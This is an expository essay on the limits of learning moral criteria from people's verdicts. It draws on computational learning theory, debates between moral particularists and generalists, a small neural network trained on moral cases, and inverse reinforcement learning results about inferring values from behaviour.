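If he errs one time in twenty, a sum of twenty verdicts is right 56% of the time. If he errs one time in four, even a sum of ten is right only 50.05% of the time.

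She could stop combining verdicts and instead test every parity rule against her sample, keeping the one that fits best. The number of cases she needs still grows only in proportion to the number of features, but the number of rules she has to test doubles with each added feature. The table below assumes a computer that can test a billion rules a second.

| Features | Parity rules | Cases that suffice without errors | Time to test every rule |
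|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 338 | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 615 | 18 minutes |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 1,447 | 40 trillion years |

With twenty features, the judge's mistakes hardly affect the search, and the problem becomes serious only when there are many more features. Blum and colleagues found a method that is somewhat faster than testing every rule, but its running time and the number of cases it needs still grow almost exponentially with the number of features. Nobody knows a fast method, and computer scientists generally believe there isn't one.

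Parity rules are hard to learn partly because getting most of the rule right doesn't improve the learner's verdicts. If the true rule uses seven features and she has identified six, her verdicts on evenly mixed cases are right half the time, and she gets no sign that she is close. Averages don't help either, because acts with any one of the seven features are morally wrong exactly as often as acts without it. Many methods that cope with noise estimate averages like these, and methods that use only such averages provably can't learn parity rules efficiently.

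Other short rules are hard to find even when every verdict is correct. A *pseudorandom function* is a short program that uses a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the verdict on any case, but without it, no feasible test can distinguish the verdicts from coin tosses. As Aaronson explains, a learner who could predict new verdicts would have such a test, so if pseudorandom functions exist, she can't predict them. The bound still holds, and 1,835 cases would be enough to rule out every bad key, but she has no feasible way to find a key that fits them.

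In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant found hard examples even among simpler rules, such as formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". They compare the learner to an eavesdropper called Eve. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but keeps the decryption key secret. Eve can use the program to produce as many examples as she likes of coded messages paired with their meanings. The rule for decrypting is short, but if Eve could learn it from these examples, she could break the code. So if such codes are secure, some short rules are unlearnable in practice, even for a learner who only wants to do slightly better than guessing. The result depends on unproven assumptions, such as that no fast method can factor certain large numbers.

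### What a random sample leaves out

A much simpler obstacle is that part of a rule may also rarely apply. Suppose an "unless" clause applies to one case in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains no example of it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 0.37, and it takes nearly 3,000 cases to be 95% sure of seeing one. Missing the clause is unimportant under the PAC standard, because the learner then misjudges only 0.1% of cases. Kearns and Valiant say that a hypothesis may "ignore" such examples for this reason.

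That attitude is reasonable for recognising dogs, but in ethics the rare cases, such as the exception for a million deaths, may be the ones where most is at stake. The learner could demand a smaller $\varepsilon$, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ she would need about 25,000 cases for a class the size of the "all of these" rules. And if the judge makes a mistake in one of every hundred verdicts, the learner will see roughly ten mistakes for each genuine exception, so she may dismiss the exception as another mistake.

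A short rule can also be hard to learn if it depends on a feature the learner doesn't record. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses surveys about kidney transplants. One pair of profiles lists the years of life each patient would gain, their elderly dependants, their years of waiting and their working hours. Suppose a doctor choosing between real patients also gave weight to something missing from the profiles, such as whether a patient had once donated a kidney to his sister. The doctor could then give opposite verdicts on two pairs that looked identical to the learner, which would at least warn her that something was missing. It would be worse if past donors tended to be older, because the learner might conclude that the doctor favoured older patients and still predict most of the verdicts in her sample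 correctly.

A learner can also record all the right features but consider only the wrong ways of combining them. Keswani and colleagues simulated a respondent who decided by answering a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a learner that considered only weighted sums of the features. Even the weighted sum closest to the respondent's choices predicted them rather badly.

The bound also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which Aaronson thinks is the most serious limitation. He says PAC learning describes a student who prepares for an exam by working through last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike anything yet observed. He says we still lack a good mathematical model of the second kind of learning, which a learner of ethics may need. If her sample consists of everyday promises and lies, the bound applies only to more cases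 like those. She might misjudge every case like Transplant or a million deaths, and the bound would still hold.

### Choosing the cases

So far the learner has taken whatever cases came along. She may do much better if she can choose which cases to ask the judge about. Suppose that breaking a promise is permissible if it prevents enough harm, that harm comes in 1,024 levels, and that she wants to find the lowest level that is enough. She first asks about level 512, which rules out half the levels whatever the answer. She then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten questions are enough to find the exact level.

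An argument that Schapire and Cofer give for thresholds implies that 74 random cases would probably bring her error below 5%. To be 95% sure of the exact level, she would need about 3,800 cases if all levels were equally likely, because she would have to see the levels just above and just below the line.

Choosing cases also helps her find the relevant features. Suppose she records 1,000 features and the verdict depends on only ten of them. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten features, and Servedio reports that with random cases no known method does better in general than trying all the possibilities. If she can ask questions, she can take a wrong act and a permissible one, change the first to match the second on half of the features where they differ, and ask for a verdict on the result. Whichever verdict she gets, she now has a wrong act and a permissible one that differ in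 only half as many features. About ten such questions lead her to a single feature that matters. Thomson's extra bit of track in Loop is a similar test of whether one change in the story alters the verdict.

A learner who can choose which cases to ask about can learn a parity rule even if the judge sometimes errs. To find out whether a feature is in the rule, she can ask about pairs of acts that differ only in that feature and see whether the verdict usually changes. If the judge errs independently one time in ten, each pair gives her the right answer 82% of the time. With 100 features, 38 pairs for each are enough to get the whole rule right with probability 95%. That takes 7,600 verdicts, whereas searching for the rule that fits a given collection of verdicts would take 40 trillion years. Noisy parity is therefore much less of a problem for a learner who can question a patient judge than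 for one who has to work with the verdicts she is given.

Angluin and Kharitonov show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, no fast method learns every formula of "and", "or" and "not", even if the learner chooses the cases. Asking questions can also make her more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because each question depends on the previous answers. If the judge gets one answer in twenty wrong, all ten answers in the search for the threshold are right only about 60% of the time. An early wrong answer sends her to the wrong half of the scale, and if she never checks it, her remaining questions can't find the threshold.

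Keswani and colleagues tested this with simulated respondents, comparing random questions with questions a program selected as likely to be most informative. When a respondent's values changed drastically during the survey and there were many features, the selected questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. With few features, one of the two selection methods recovered quickly from the change and overtook random questions. That method also kept its advantage when respondents wavered only between options they rated about equally.

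A learner who picks her own cases may also choose strange ones, such as Loop, and Sprigge's doubts about intuitions would then apply to the answers.

### Learning how an official weighs people's interests

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on how many examples are needed to learn a family of criteria taken directly from ethics and economics. In one example, a health official must decide whether to close schools in a pandemic. Each option gives every person some level of utility, and the official chooses as if she had a formula that turns these levels into a single score. The learner sees pairs of options and which one she chose from each pair, and tries to recover the formula.

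They assume that it is a weighted power mean. For $d$ people with utilities $u_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the score is

$$M = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, this is the weighted average, which a utilitarian would use. As $p$ falls, low utilities count for more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the utility of the worst-off person. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so a weighted product of the utilities replaces it.

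Suppose one option gives two equally weighted people 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The averages are 5 and 4, so a utilitarian prefers the first option, but someone who cares only about the worst-off person prefers the second. The scores are equal at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, because $\left((3+1)/2\right)^2 = 4$, so the official's choice shows whether her $p$ is above or below $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If the second option gave them 3 each, the dividing point would be 0. A learner who could choose the options could therefore narrow down $p$ by halving, much as with the threshold for promises.

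Since $p$ can take infinitely many values, $\ln|H|$ is infinite and the simple bound fails. Pardeshi and colleagues use a more general bound that replaces $\ln|H|$ with the *VC dimension* of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible combination of verdicts. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give either verdict on a single level of harm, but no threshold rule can permit breaking the promise at a lower level and forbid it at a higher one.

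If the learner knows how much weight the official gives each person, the VC dimension is less than $2(\log_2 d + 1)$, which is under 42 for a million people, and the number of comparisons she needs grows in proportion to $\log d$. If she also has to learn the weights, that number grows in proportion to $d \log d$. When each choice is wrong at random with probability $\rho$, she needs $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is about 1.6 times as many if one choice in ten is wrong and 25 times as many if four in ten are.

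These bounds apply to the number of cases needed, and finding the best fit to those cases is again a separate problem. Pardeshi and colleagues try a range of values for $p$ and gradually improve the weights for each, but they have no proof that this always finds the best fit. They tested the method on utilities that earlier researchers had modelled for 18 people connected with a food-donation charity. They simulated a decision-maker with $p = -1.62$ and random weights, and generated noisy choices from it. With more comparisons and less noise, the learned weights came closer to the true ones, though the estimates of $p$ varied more than when the method learned from the scores themselves.

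The result is encouraging, but the learner is given everyone's utilities in each case. As with "maximise happiness", most of the difficulty could be in finding a measure of welfare. A successful learner would also be learning what the official cares about, and she may be wrong about what matters.

Two papers study a related problem, in which the learner can ask each member of a large population only one or two questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one question per person is enough to estimate average welfare, if the number of people grows in proportion to the number of features that describe an option. But an average doesn't show how equally welfare is distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares two options with the same average utility, one that gives everyone 2 and one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. One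 comparison from each person can't show which option an egalitarian should prefer, but two from each person can, under mild conditions on how people's preferences vary. For an egalitarian learner, a second answer from the same people may therefore be more useful than any number of single answers from new people.

### Does morality resemble the hard examples?

Some moral reasons count for an act in one context and against it in another, as defenders of holism about reasons emphasise. People's amusement is usually a reason to tell a joke, but if they are laughing at someone's humiliation, their amusement may make telling it worse. Every feature in a parity rule is a little like this, because adding it can make a permissible act wrong or a wrong act permissible, depending on which other features are present.

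Moral criteria resemble parity rules only up to a point. Whether amusement counts for or against a joke seems to depend on one or two other facts, whereas in a parity rule it would depend on every other feature in the rule. Twenty features form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a learner can treat each of these as a feature. Servedio shows that this makes many rules quick to learn, provided the combinations stay small. Moral features are also informative on their own. With evenly mixed cases, a learner can infer nothing from the presence of one feature in a parity rule over several, but she can infer a great deal about whether an act is wrong from the fact that it kills someone. She can start from tendencies like that and look for exceptions.

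The hardness results show, given their assumptions, that no fast method learns *every* rule in some class. A particular rule in that class, even a moral criterion, could still be as easy to find as "wrong if someone dies who did not consent". Cryptographers design functions to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that morality has a similar form. If ordinary verdicts looked random to anyone without a key, people could hardly anticipate each other's reactions to new cases as well as they do. But this is evidence about the maxims people judge by, and the criterion could still be harder to find.

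The other obstacles can arise whatever form the criterion takes. "Keep your promises unless someone will die" is about as simple as a moral rule can be, but a learner who sees only promises to return books and turn up for dinner will conclude that promises must always be kept.

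## Whether there is a principle behind the judgements at all

A learner who searches for the rule behind a set of verdicts assumes that one exists. Particularists think she may be mistaken. The boldest hold that there are no true moral principles. A more cautious form of particularism, perhaps the strongest defensible version according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that some principles exist but denies that good moral judgement depends on them. On this view, principles are crutches that a morally sensitive person doesn't need. Generalists hold that moral judgement does depend on principles.

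If the bold version is true, there is no short criterion to find. If only the cautious version is true, a short criterion may exist, but the people whose verdicts the learner collects may not use it.

### Reasons that change sides

The best-known argument for particularism starts from *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count for nothing, or against, in another. *Atomism* is the opposing view that a reason always counts in the same direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is about to make a funny remark. If her listeners will enjoy it, its humour is a reason to make it. If they have been gloomy for too long, the humour is a stronger reason. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. Holists call a fact that allows a feature to be a reason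 an enabler, and one that stops it from being a reason a defeater.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, offers many such cases. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) describes one of them. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if you learn that the book is stolen. Dancy adds that reasons outside ethics plainly vary in this way. That a place will be nearly empty is sometimes a good reason to go there and sometimes a good reason to stay away. He asks why moral reasons should be the only ones that never vary.

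An atomist can reply that the full reason to return the book was something like "I borrowed it from its rightful owner", rather than just "I borrowed it", and that this fuller reason always counts the same way. But the more context she adds to each reason, the less often that reason will recur, and the less a learner can carry over from one case to the next. Roger Crisp replies instead that lying may count differently in different cases, but dishonesty always counts against an act. Particularists answer with the example of an officer who is cruel to his soldiers to prepare them for battle. Crisp's reply also gives little help to a learner whose cases are described in non-moral terms, because she would first have to learn which lies are dishonest.

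Even if holism is true, there can still be principles, because a principle can specify when a reason changes. "A remark's humour counts in its favour if the listeners will enjoy it and nobody will be hurt, and otherwise counts for nothing" is a holistic rule that fits on one line. On one reading, Kant's ethics has this form too, since a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative. Parity rules are even more holistic, yet twenty bits can specify any parity rule over twenty features.

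Dancy has replied that if holism is true, any principle that happened to fit would be a "cosmic accident". The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge disagree, arguing that if being good *is* being a pleasure that isn't malicious, it is no accident that pleasure counts in some cases and not in others. Whether there are principles therefore depends on what goodness is, which holism doesn't settle.

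Richard Holton's mild particularism also allows for principles, holding that every verdict has one but that no finite set of principles covers all verdicts. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". The words "that's it" mean that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. A lie that protects someone from a murderer is therefore not an exception, because a different principle supersedes the first, perhaps "if a lie saves an innocent life, and that's it, then it is right". Further facts might make a third principle apply, and the series of principles may have no end.

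The "that's it" clause keeps each of Holton's principles short, but it makes them hard to use. To apply one to a new case, a learner has to know that nothing supersedes it, and whether anything does may depend on principles she hasn't yet learned.

### A function without a shape

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, meaning two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. People rely on this when they argue. Tsu reports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example of someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural. Others will ask why she doesn't oppose spectacles, and she has to find a relevant difference or change her mind.

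Supervenience guarantees that some function takes complete non-moral descriptions to verdicts, but not that the function can be stated briefly. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe every case completely. Each of the $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible criteria gives exactly one verdict on each type of case, so all of them respect supervenience, even one produced by tossing a coin for each type. Fewer than one in a thousand of these criteria can be written as a program at least eleven bits shorter than their full table of verdicts. If there is no limit to the features that can matter, the function may have no finite statement.

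Both sides therefore agree that this function is not what they mean by a moral principle. It would include many irrelevant facts, and it wouldn't explain why any act is wrong.

John McDowell claims that cruel acts, or wrong acts, may have nothing in common that anyone could express in non-moral terms. Philosophers call a concept *shapeless* when this is true of it. Tsu illustrates the idea with filial piety. In China, a grown man who dresses in bright costumes and dances for his aged parents may be showing piety towards them. A foreigner could watch several of these dances and notice what they share without understanding why they are pious. On McDowell's view, the foreigner lacks the relevant "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein that covers shared interests, humour and feeling for what is outrageous.

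There are two versions of the shapelessness claim, and only the stronger one rules out a short criterion. The weaker version is that no non-moral description is part of the *meaning* of a moral word. Even if that is true, someone who knew exactly which acts were wrong might still discover a description that fitted them all, much as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. The stronger version is that no such description exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that reflection on moral concepts doesn't seem enough to establish this.

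McDowell calls it a "deep-rooted prejudice" to assume that anyone who judges consistently must be guided by a principle that could be written down (quoted in Benedict Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, 2006). He thinks that a kind person instead has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, something like a perceptual capacity. This may describe how judging feels, but it is also compatible with generalism. English speakers can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules that most of them couldn't state.

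### The argument from patterns

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that people's competence with moral words shows that the stronger claim about shapelessness is false. Their argument has four premises:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never met before.
3. They could do this only if right acts share a pattern in non-moral terms, which they have picked up.
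4. A pattern that connects the non-moral features of acts with their rightness is a moral principle.

It follows that there is at least one true moral principle.

A follower of McDowell can agree that the examples are finite and still say that people learn from more than examples. The foreigner saw the dances too, but he lacked the relevant upbringing. Tsu concedes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept this, because people may need a particular upbringing to notice a pattern that is really there.

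It is less clear how well people apply "right" to new acts. Tsu mentions experiments that might show we have only a jumble of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgements. He sets them aside because their interpretation is disputed and both sides in this debate assume that people are competent. The more important question is how far this competence extends. McKeever and Ridge argue that someone who could judge reliably in the full range of new circumstances would need at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles. Their critics reply that nobody judges that reliably, and that a wide-ranging skill can still fail in completely new circumstances.

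The second premise also conflates two abilities, since someone may use a word as other people do without knowing what makes it apply. Children recognise birds by their feathers and wings, whereas zoologists classify them by descent. Similarly, a pattern in how people use "right" might be a good guide to right acts without being the moral criterion. It could even be a bad guide if a whole society had learned the word from prejudiced examples.

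The gap would close if the meaning of "right" fixed the criterion, for example if "right" meant "maximises happiness". Generalists would then be right, because particularists would object to such a principle even if it were true by definition, as *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023) notes. But no such definition has gained wide acceptance, and many philosophers doubt that anyone could learn how to live just by learning what a word means.

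Dancy's main objection is to the third premise. He appeals to work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. On her theory, people learn a concept by picking up its *prototypical* features, which typical examples have and others may lack. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other features to count as a bird. People could learn "right" in the same way even if no feature were common to all right acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful whether the comparison with birds proves much about "right". Particularists can at least point out that saving a drowning child and, in rare circumstances, killing someone can both be right, though the two acts seem to have little in common.

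"Having enough of the typical features" is itself a condition in non-moral terms, which is a difficulty for Dancy. Suppose people called something a bird when it had at least four of these five features: it has feathers, it has wings, it has a beak, it flies, and it hatched from an egg. A penguin would count because it has every feature except flight, while a butterfly has only three and would not. No single feature is necessary, but the rule fits in one line. So if people learn "right" from prototypes, right acts may fall under a short rule even though they have no feature in common.

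Tsu suggests another alternative, from John Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Perhaps being competent with a concept means knowing such defaults and what defeats them. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith can't adopt this account, because a pattern with exceptions isn't something that all the instances share. That is a fair objection to their wording, but a finite list of defaults and defeaters that settled every case would also be a rule, and might be a short one.

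Not every pattern may be a principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the pattern to be disjunctive, meaning that it consists of alternatives joined by "or". If some games share feature $F_1$, others share $F_2$ and the rest share $F_3$, then every game has the feature "$F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$". Tsu grants that this is more informative than a list of all the games, but he thinks they haven't shown that games, or right acts, have such a feature. Jay Garfield's objection that people can learn only short, clear patterns would also apply to a long disjunction.

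Tsu's example is jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, yet people apply it consistently to both. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to be a real commonality, just as "stealing or killing" would be a poor attempt to codify morality. But a learner can easily use a list with two entries. She has trouble when the list is too long to learn, or when she can't use it to judge a case that isn't on it.

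### What success on new cases proves

Learning theory supports part of the third premise. A learner who gives every possible criterion equal weight gets a tie on every new case. If people do better than chance, something must limit the criteria they consider or make them favour some over others. But there may still be no rule that anyone could state briefly.

According to Jackson, Dancy thinks that people learn from cases a checklist of features that *can* matter, but not which way those features will count next time. He compares such a person to a mechanic whose years in garages help him diagnose the fault in the engine in front of him.

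Suppose the learner records twenty features and knows from her checklist that only fifteen of them ever matter. Those fifteen can combine in $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ ways. Suppose also that a coin toss settled the verdict on each combination, which makes the criterion as disorderly as possible. Each combination covers 32 types of case, which differ only in the five features that don't matter. If the learner remembers one judged case for every combination, she can match any new case to a remembered one, copy its verdict, and be right about all the other 1,015,808 types of case. Yet the criterion almost certainly can't be stated in a form much shorter than the list of 32,768 verdicts, which is about 76 times as long as the rule about lives and promises.

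So she can succeed on a million new cases without a short rule. But the checklist doesn't help her with a combination of the fifteen features that she hasn't seen judged, and people seem able to judge unfamiliar combinations. To do that, she has to assume something more, perhaps that similar combinations usually get the same verdict. She can then copy the verdict on the most similar case she remembers, without ever stating a rule. This works to the extent that the assumption is true.

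Jackson, Pettit and Smith could correctly reply that her memory and her way of comparing cases together make up a program that gives a verdict on every case. If she remembers 1,000 cases, each with twenty features and a verdict, her memory takes up 21,000 bits, so the rule she follows can't be longer than that plus her method of comparison. Whenever a finite learner succeeds, then, her verdicts follow a finite pattern, but the pattern may just be a record of her past cases and her sense of what resembles what. A human being's sense of resemblance could be very complicated, especially if it includes everything McDowell means by a form of life.

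Moreover, the pattern is in the learner's rule, and the true criterion may be much longer. Suppose her rule gives the right verdict on 95% of the 1,048,576 types of case. There are roughly $2^{300{,}000}$ ways to choose which types she gets wrong, and each gives a different possible criterion. Nearly all of these criteria therefore take about 300,000 bits to state, even if her own rule is a single line.

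### A network trained on Jack and Jill

Dancy's critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small network, the Moral Case Classifier, and reached a conclusion less favorable to Dancy's view.

The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the case may include any of six motives and eight consequences. Twenty-four hidden units combine each phrase with a copy of their own previous state, and a single output unit gives the verdict. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Networks learned much better when he supplied a verdict for each part of a case as it arrived, and some couldn't learn at all when he supplied one only at the end.

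Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's example in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible, and killing someone as impermissible, when the purpose is to escape an imposed burden. The training set contained only four cases of each kind, and the network gave the intended verdict on all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind.

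He then tested the features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although he had never trained it directly on that case. When he replaced the verb with a blank that had not appeared in training, the network classified an act that freed someone from a burden as permissible. These results suggest that killing counted against an act and freedom from a burden counted in its favour.

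Guarini also examined how the hidden units arranged the cases. Killing and revenge tended to move a case towards the impermissible end of the main axis, while self-defence and freedom from a burden moved it towards the permissible end. By one statistical measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. He explains this by saying that the two features had opposite effects throughout, and that freedom outweighed killing in the hidden units but not in the output. This arrangement would be hard to explain if the network had treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole.

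Guarini concludes that the network had learned weak contributory standards, each of which fixes the direction in which a feature counts but lets its weight vary with the context. He also allows a standard to have enablers and defeaters, as long as the list is short enough for someone to use in reasoning. This puts him between Dancy and the atomists. The standards are only implicit in the network's connections, so the network could follow them without containing explicit statements of them.

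The result is weaker evidence about morality than about the network. Guarini chose both the phrases and the verdicts, so the network may have just recovered his own standards. The test cases also used the same small set of phrases as the training cases, so they did not test the particularist claim that new features can always turn out to matter.

Guarini argues more generally that a learner needs default directions. Without them, he says, we would be "massive lookup tables", with nothing to apply to a new case. Parity rules show that this claim is too strong. When cases are evenly mixed, no feature in a parity rule over several features has a default direction, yet a learner who knows she is looking for such a rule can find it from twenty suitable verdicts.

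People may still rely on defaults, as an example from Guarini suggests. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. To get out, they must kill him in one version, wound him gravely in another, and only ask him to exert himself a little in a third. Someone might think all three acts permissible and still find the killing much more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini's explanation is that killing and wounding still count against the act even when saving everyone outweighs them. A learner couldn't infer this from the three verdicts alone, so it would also have to ask which cases seem alike.

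## Learning values from judgements that contain systematic errors

Random mistakes in moral judgements do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but systematic mistakes don't. If nearly everyone recoils from a certain kind of act for the same bad reason, collecting more verdicts won't correct the error. To infer people's values from such verdicts, a learner needs an *error model*, an account of how people's judgements or choices depart from what they value. But the learner can't determine from the verdicts which error model is correct. Computer scientists have studied this problem mainly for choices, so it is easiest to start there.

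### What a rational person's choices reveal

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner watches someone act and tries to infer the reward function behind the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

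Some economists do much the same thing, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields assume that people act to maximise their expected reward. Researchers infer rewards instead of just copying behaviour because rewards may carry over to new situations. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily that Danes' past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under a low tax. Economists used car owners' choices under the high tax to infer their preferences, then used those preferences to predict their choices under lower taxes.

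But even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. If every outcome had the same reward, nothing anyone did could be a mistake, so a constant reward function fits any behaviour. Martin also points out in a set of lecture slides that multiplying every reward by five doesn't change how a rational person acts, which is harmless because her ranking of the options stays the same. To avoid reward functions like the constant one, Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible.

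A less obvious ambiguity concerns rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a man walks through a park to a café, and a reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 as much to him. Perhaps he cares only about the café. But he would walk the same way if he also gained 4.5 units on entering the park and lost 5 on leaving it a step later, since $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. In general, a learner can pick any function $\Phi$ of the situation and replace the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ with

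$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Over a whole route the extra terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting point. Every route gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best. This is called potential shaping.

Recent work has described these ambiguities more precisely without removing them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behaviour determines a reward function only up to potential shaping, however much data the learner has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that the rewards can be narrowed down further for agents whose choices are random in a particular way, but the learner must observe them acting on the same rewards under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic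 Games* (2026) shows that a single fixed pair of strategies may not reveal a player's exact rewards. Its weaker goal is to find rewards that lead to roughly the same best responses, but one fixed pair may not be enough for that either.

In these results, the learner knows how the person chooses actions based on rewards, and the person is rational or nearly so. A learner who doesn't know how the person chooses is in a much worse position.

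### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner who has to infer a person's rationality along with her values. They call everything the person would do, in every situation, her *policy*, and write it as $\pi$. A *planner* $p$ is whatever turns her reward function $R$ into a policy, including all her biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

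$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the rewards are.

Suppose Nora visits her sick father one afternoon instead of staying at home. At dinner that day, some guests mock an absent friend of hers, and she keeps quiet instead of speaking up. Most people would say that she wanted to do right by both her father and her friend but lost her nerve at dinner. The table compares this sensible account with four others that Armstrong and Mindermann's method generates.

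| Account | Reward for visiting / staying at home | Reward for speaking up / keeping quiet | How Nora chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the better option, but the worse one if the better means confronting people |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Visits and keeps quiet, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always takes the better option |
| Contrary | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always takes the worse option |
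| Reversed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the worse option, but the better one if speaking up would mean confronting people |

All five accounts predict exactly what Nora did. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and contrary accounts degenerate. In the greedy account, Nora wants whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. In the contrary account, she never gets anything right. The reversed account changes both signs in the sensible account, so Nora hates her father and her friend but is bad at acting on that hatred.

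If we ignore ties, Nora can have four sets of preferences, because she prefers one option or the other in each of the two choices. She can also behave in four ways. A planner assigns one of these behaviours to each set of preferences, so there are $4^4 = 256$ planners and 1,024 pairs of planner and preferences. Only 256 of these pairs fit her actual behaviour, 64 for each set of preferences. A learner who initially considered all the pairs equally likely would therefore still consider all four sets of preferences equally likely.

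Reversed accounts can be quite natural. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a woman playing poker holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the unlikely hand.

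In practice we'd watch how she plays when she knows what he holds. But this helps only because we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to observe. Even Nora's remark "I wish I'd spoken up" is part of her policy. A learner who treats that remark as evidence about her values has assumed that people's regrets reflect what they care about. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind *normative*, because it determines what counts as a value or a mistake, and it can't be learned from behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

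The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help Nora. A theorem by Tom Everitt and others implies that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes his choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd accounts of Nora are no more complicated than the sensible one, as measured by description length.

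Suppose the shortest sensible account of a real person takes 10,000 bits. A program can work out her whole policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, which might take another 50 bits of instructions. So her policy has a description of at most 10,050 bits. Turning this into an indifferent account only requires adding "she does this whatever the rewards" and a reward of zero, which might take 50 bits more. The same argument works for any account that fits her behaviour, including the very shortest, so in general

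$$K(\text{indifferent account}) \le K(\text{any account that fits}) + c,$$

where $K$ is description length and $c$ is a constant, 100 bits in this example. Greedy and contrary accounts satisfy the same inequality. A reversed account is about as long as the sensible one, since it differs only by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this part for "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, finding the option with the highest reward and adding a minus sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this. But the proof would fail in a language contrived to favour the sensible account, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages.

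The proof also leaves a gap. People who use description length as a guide to probability usually halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible account were the shortest of all and the indifferent one were 100 bits longer, the sensible one would be $2^{100}$ times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones, which they offer as a conjecture.

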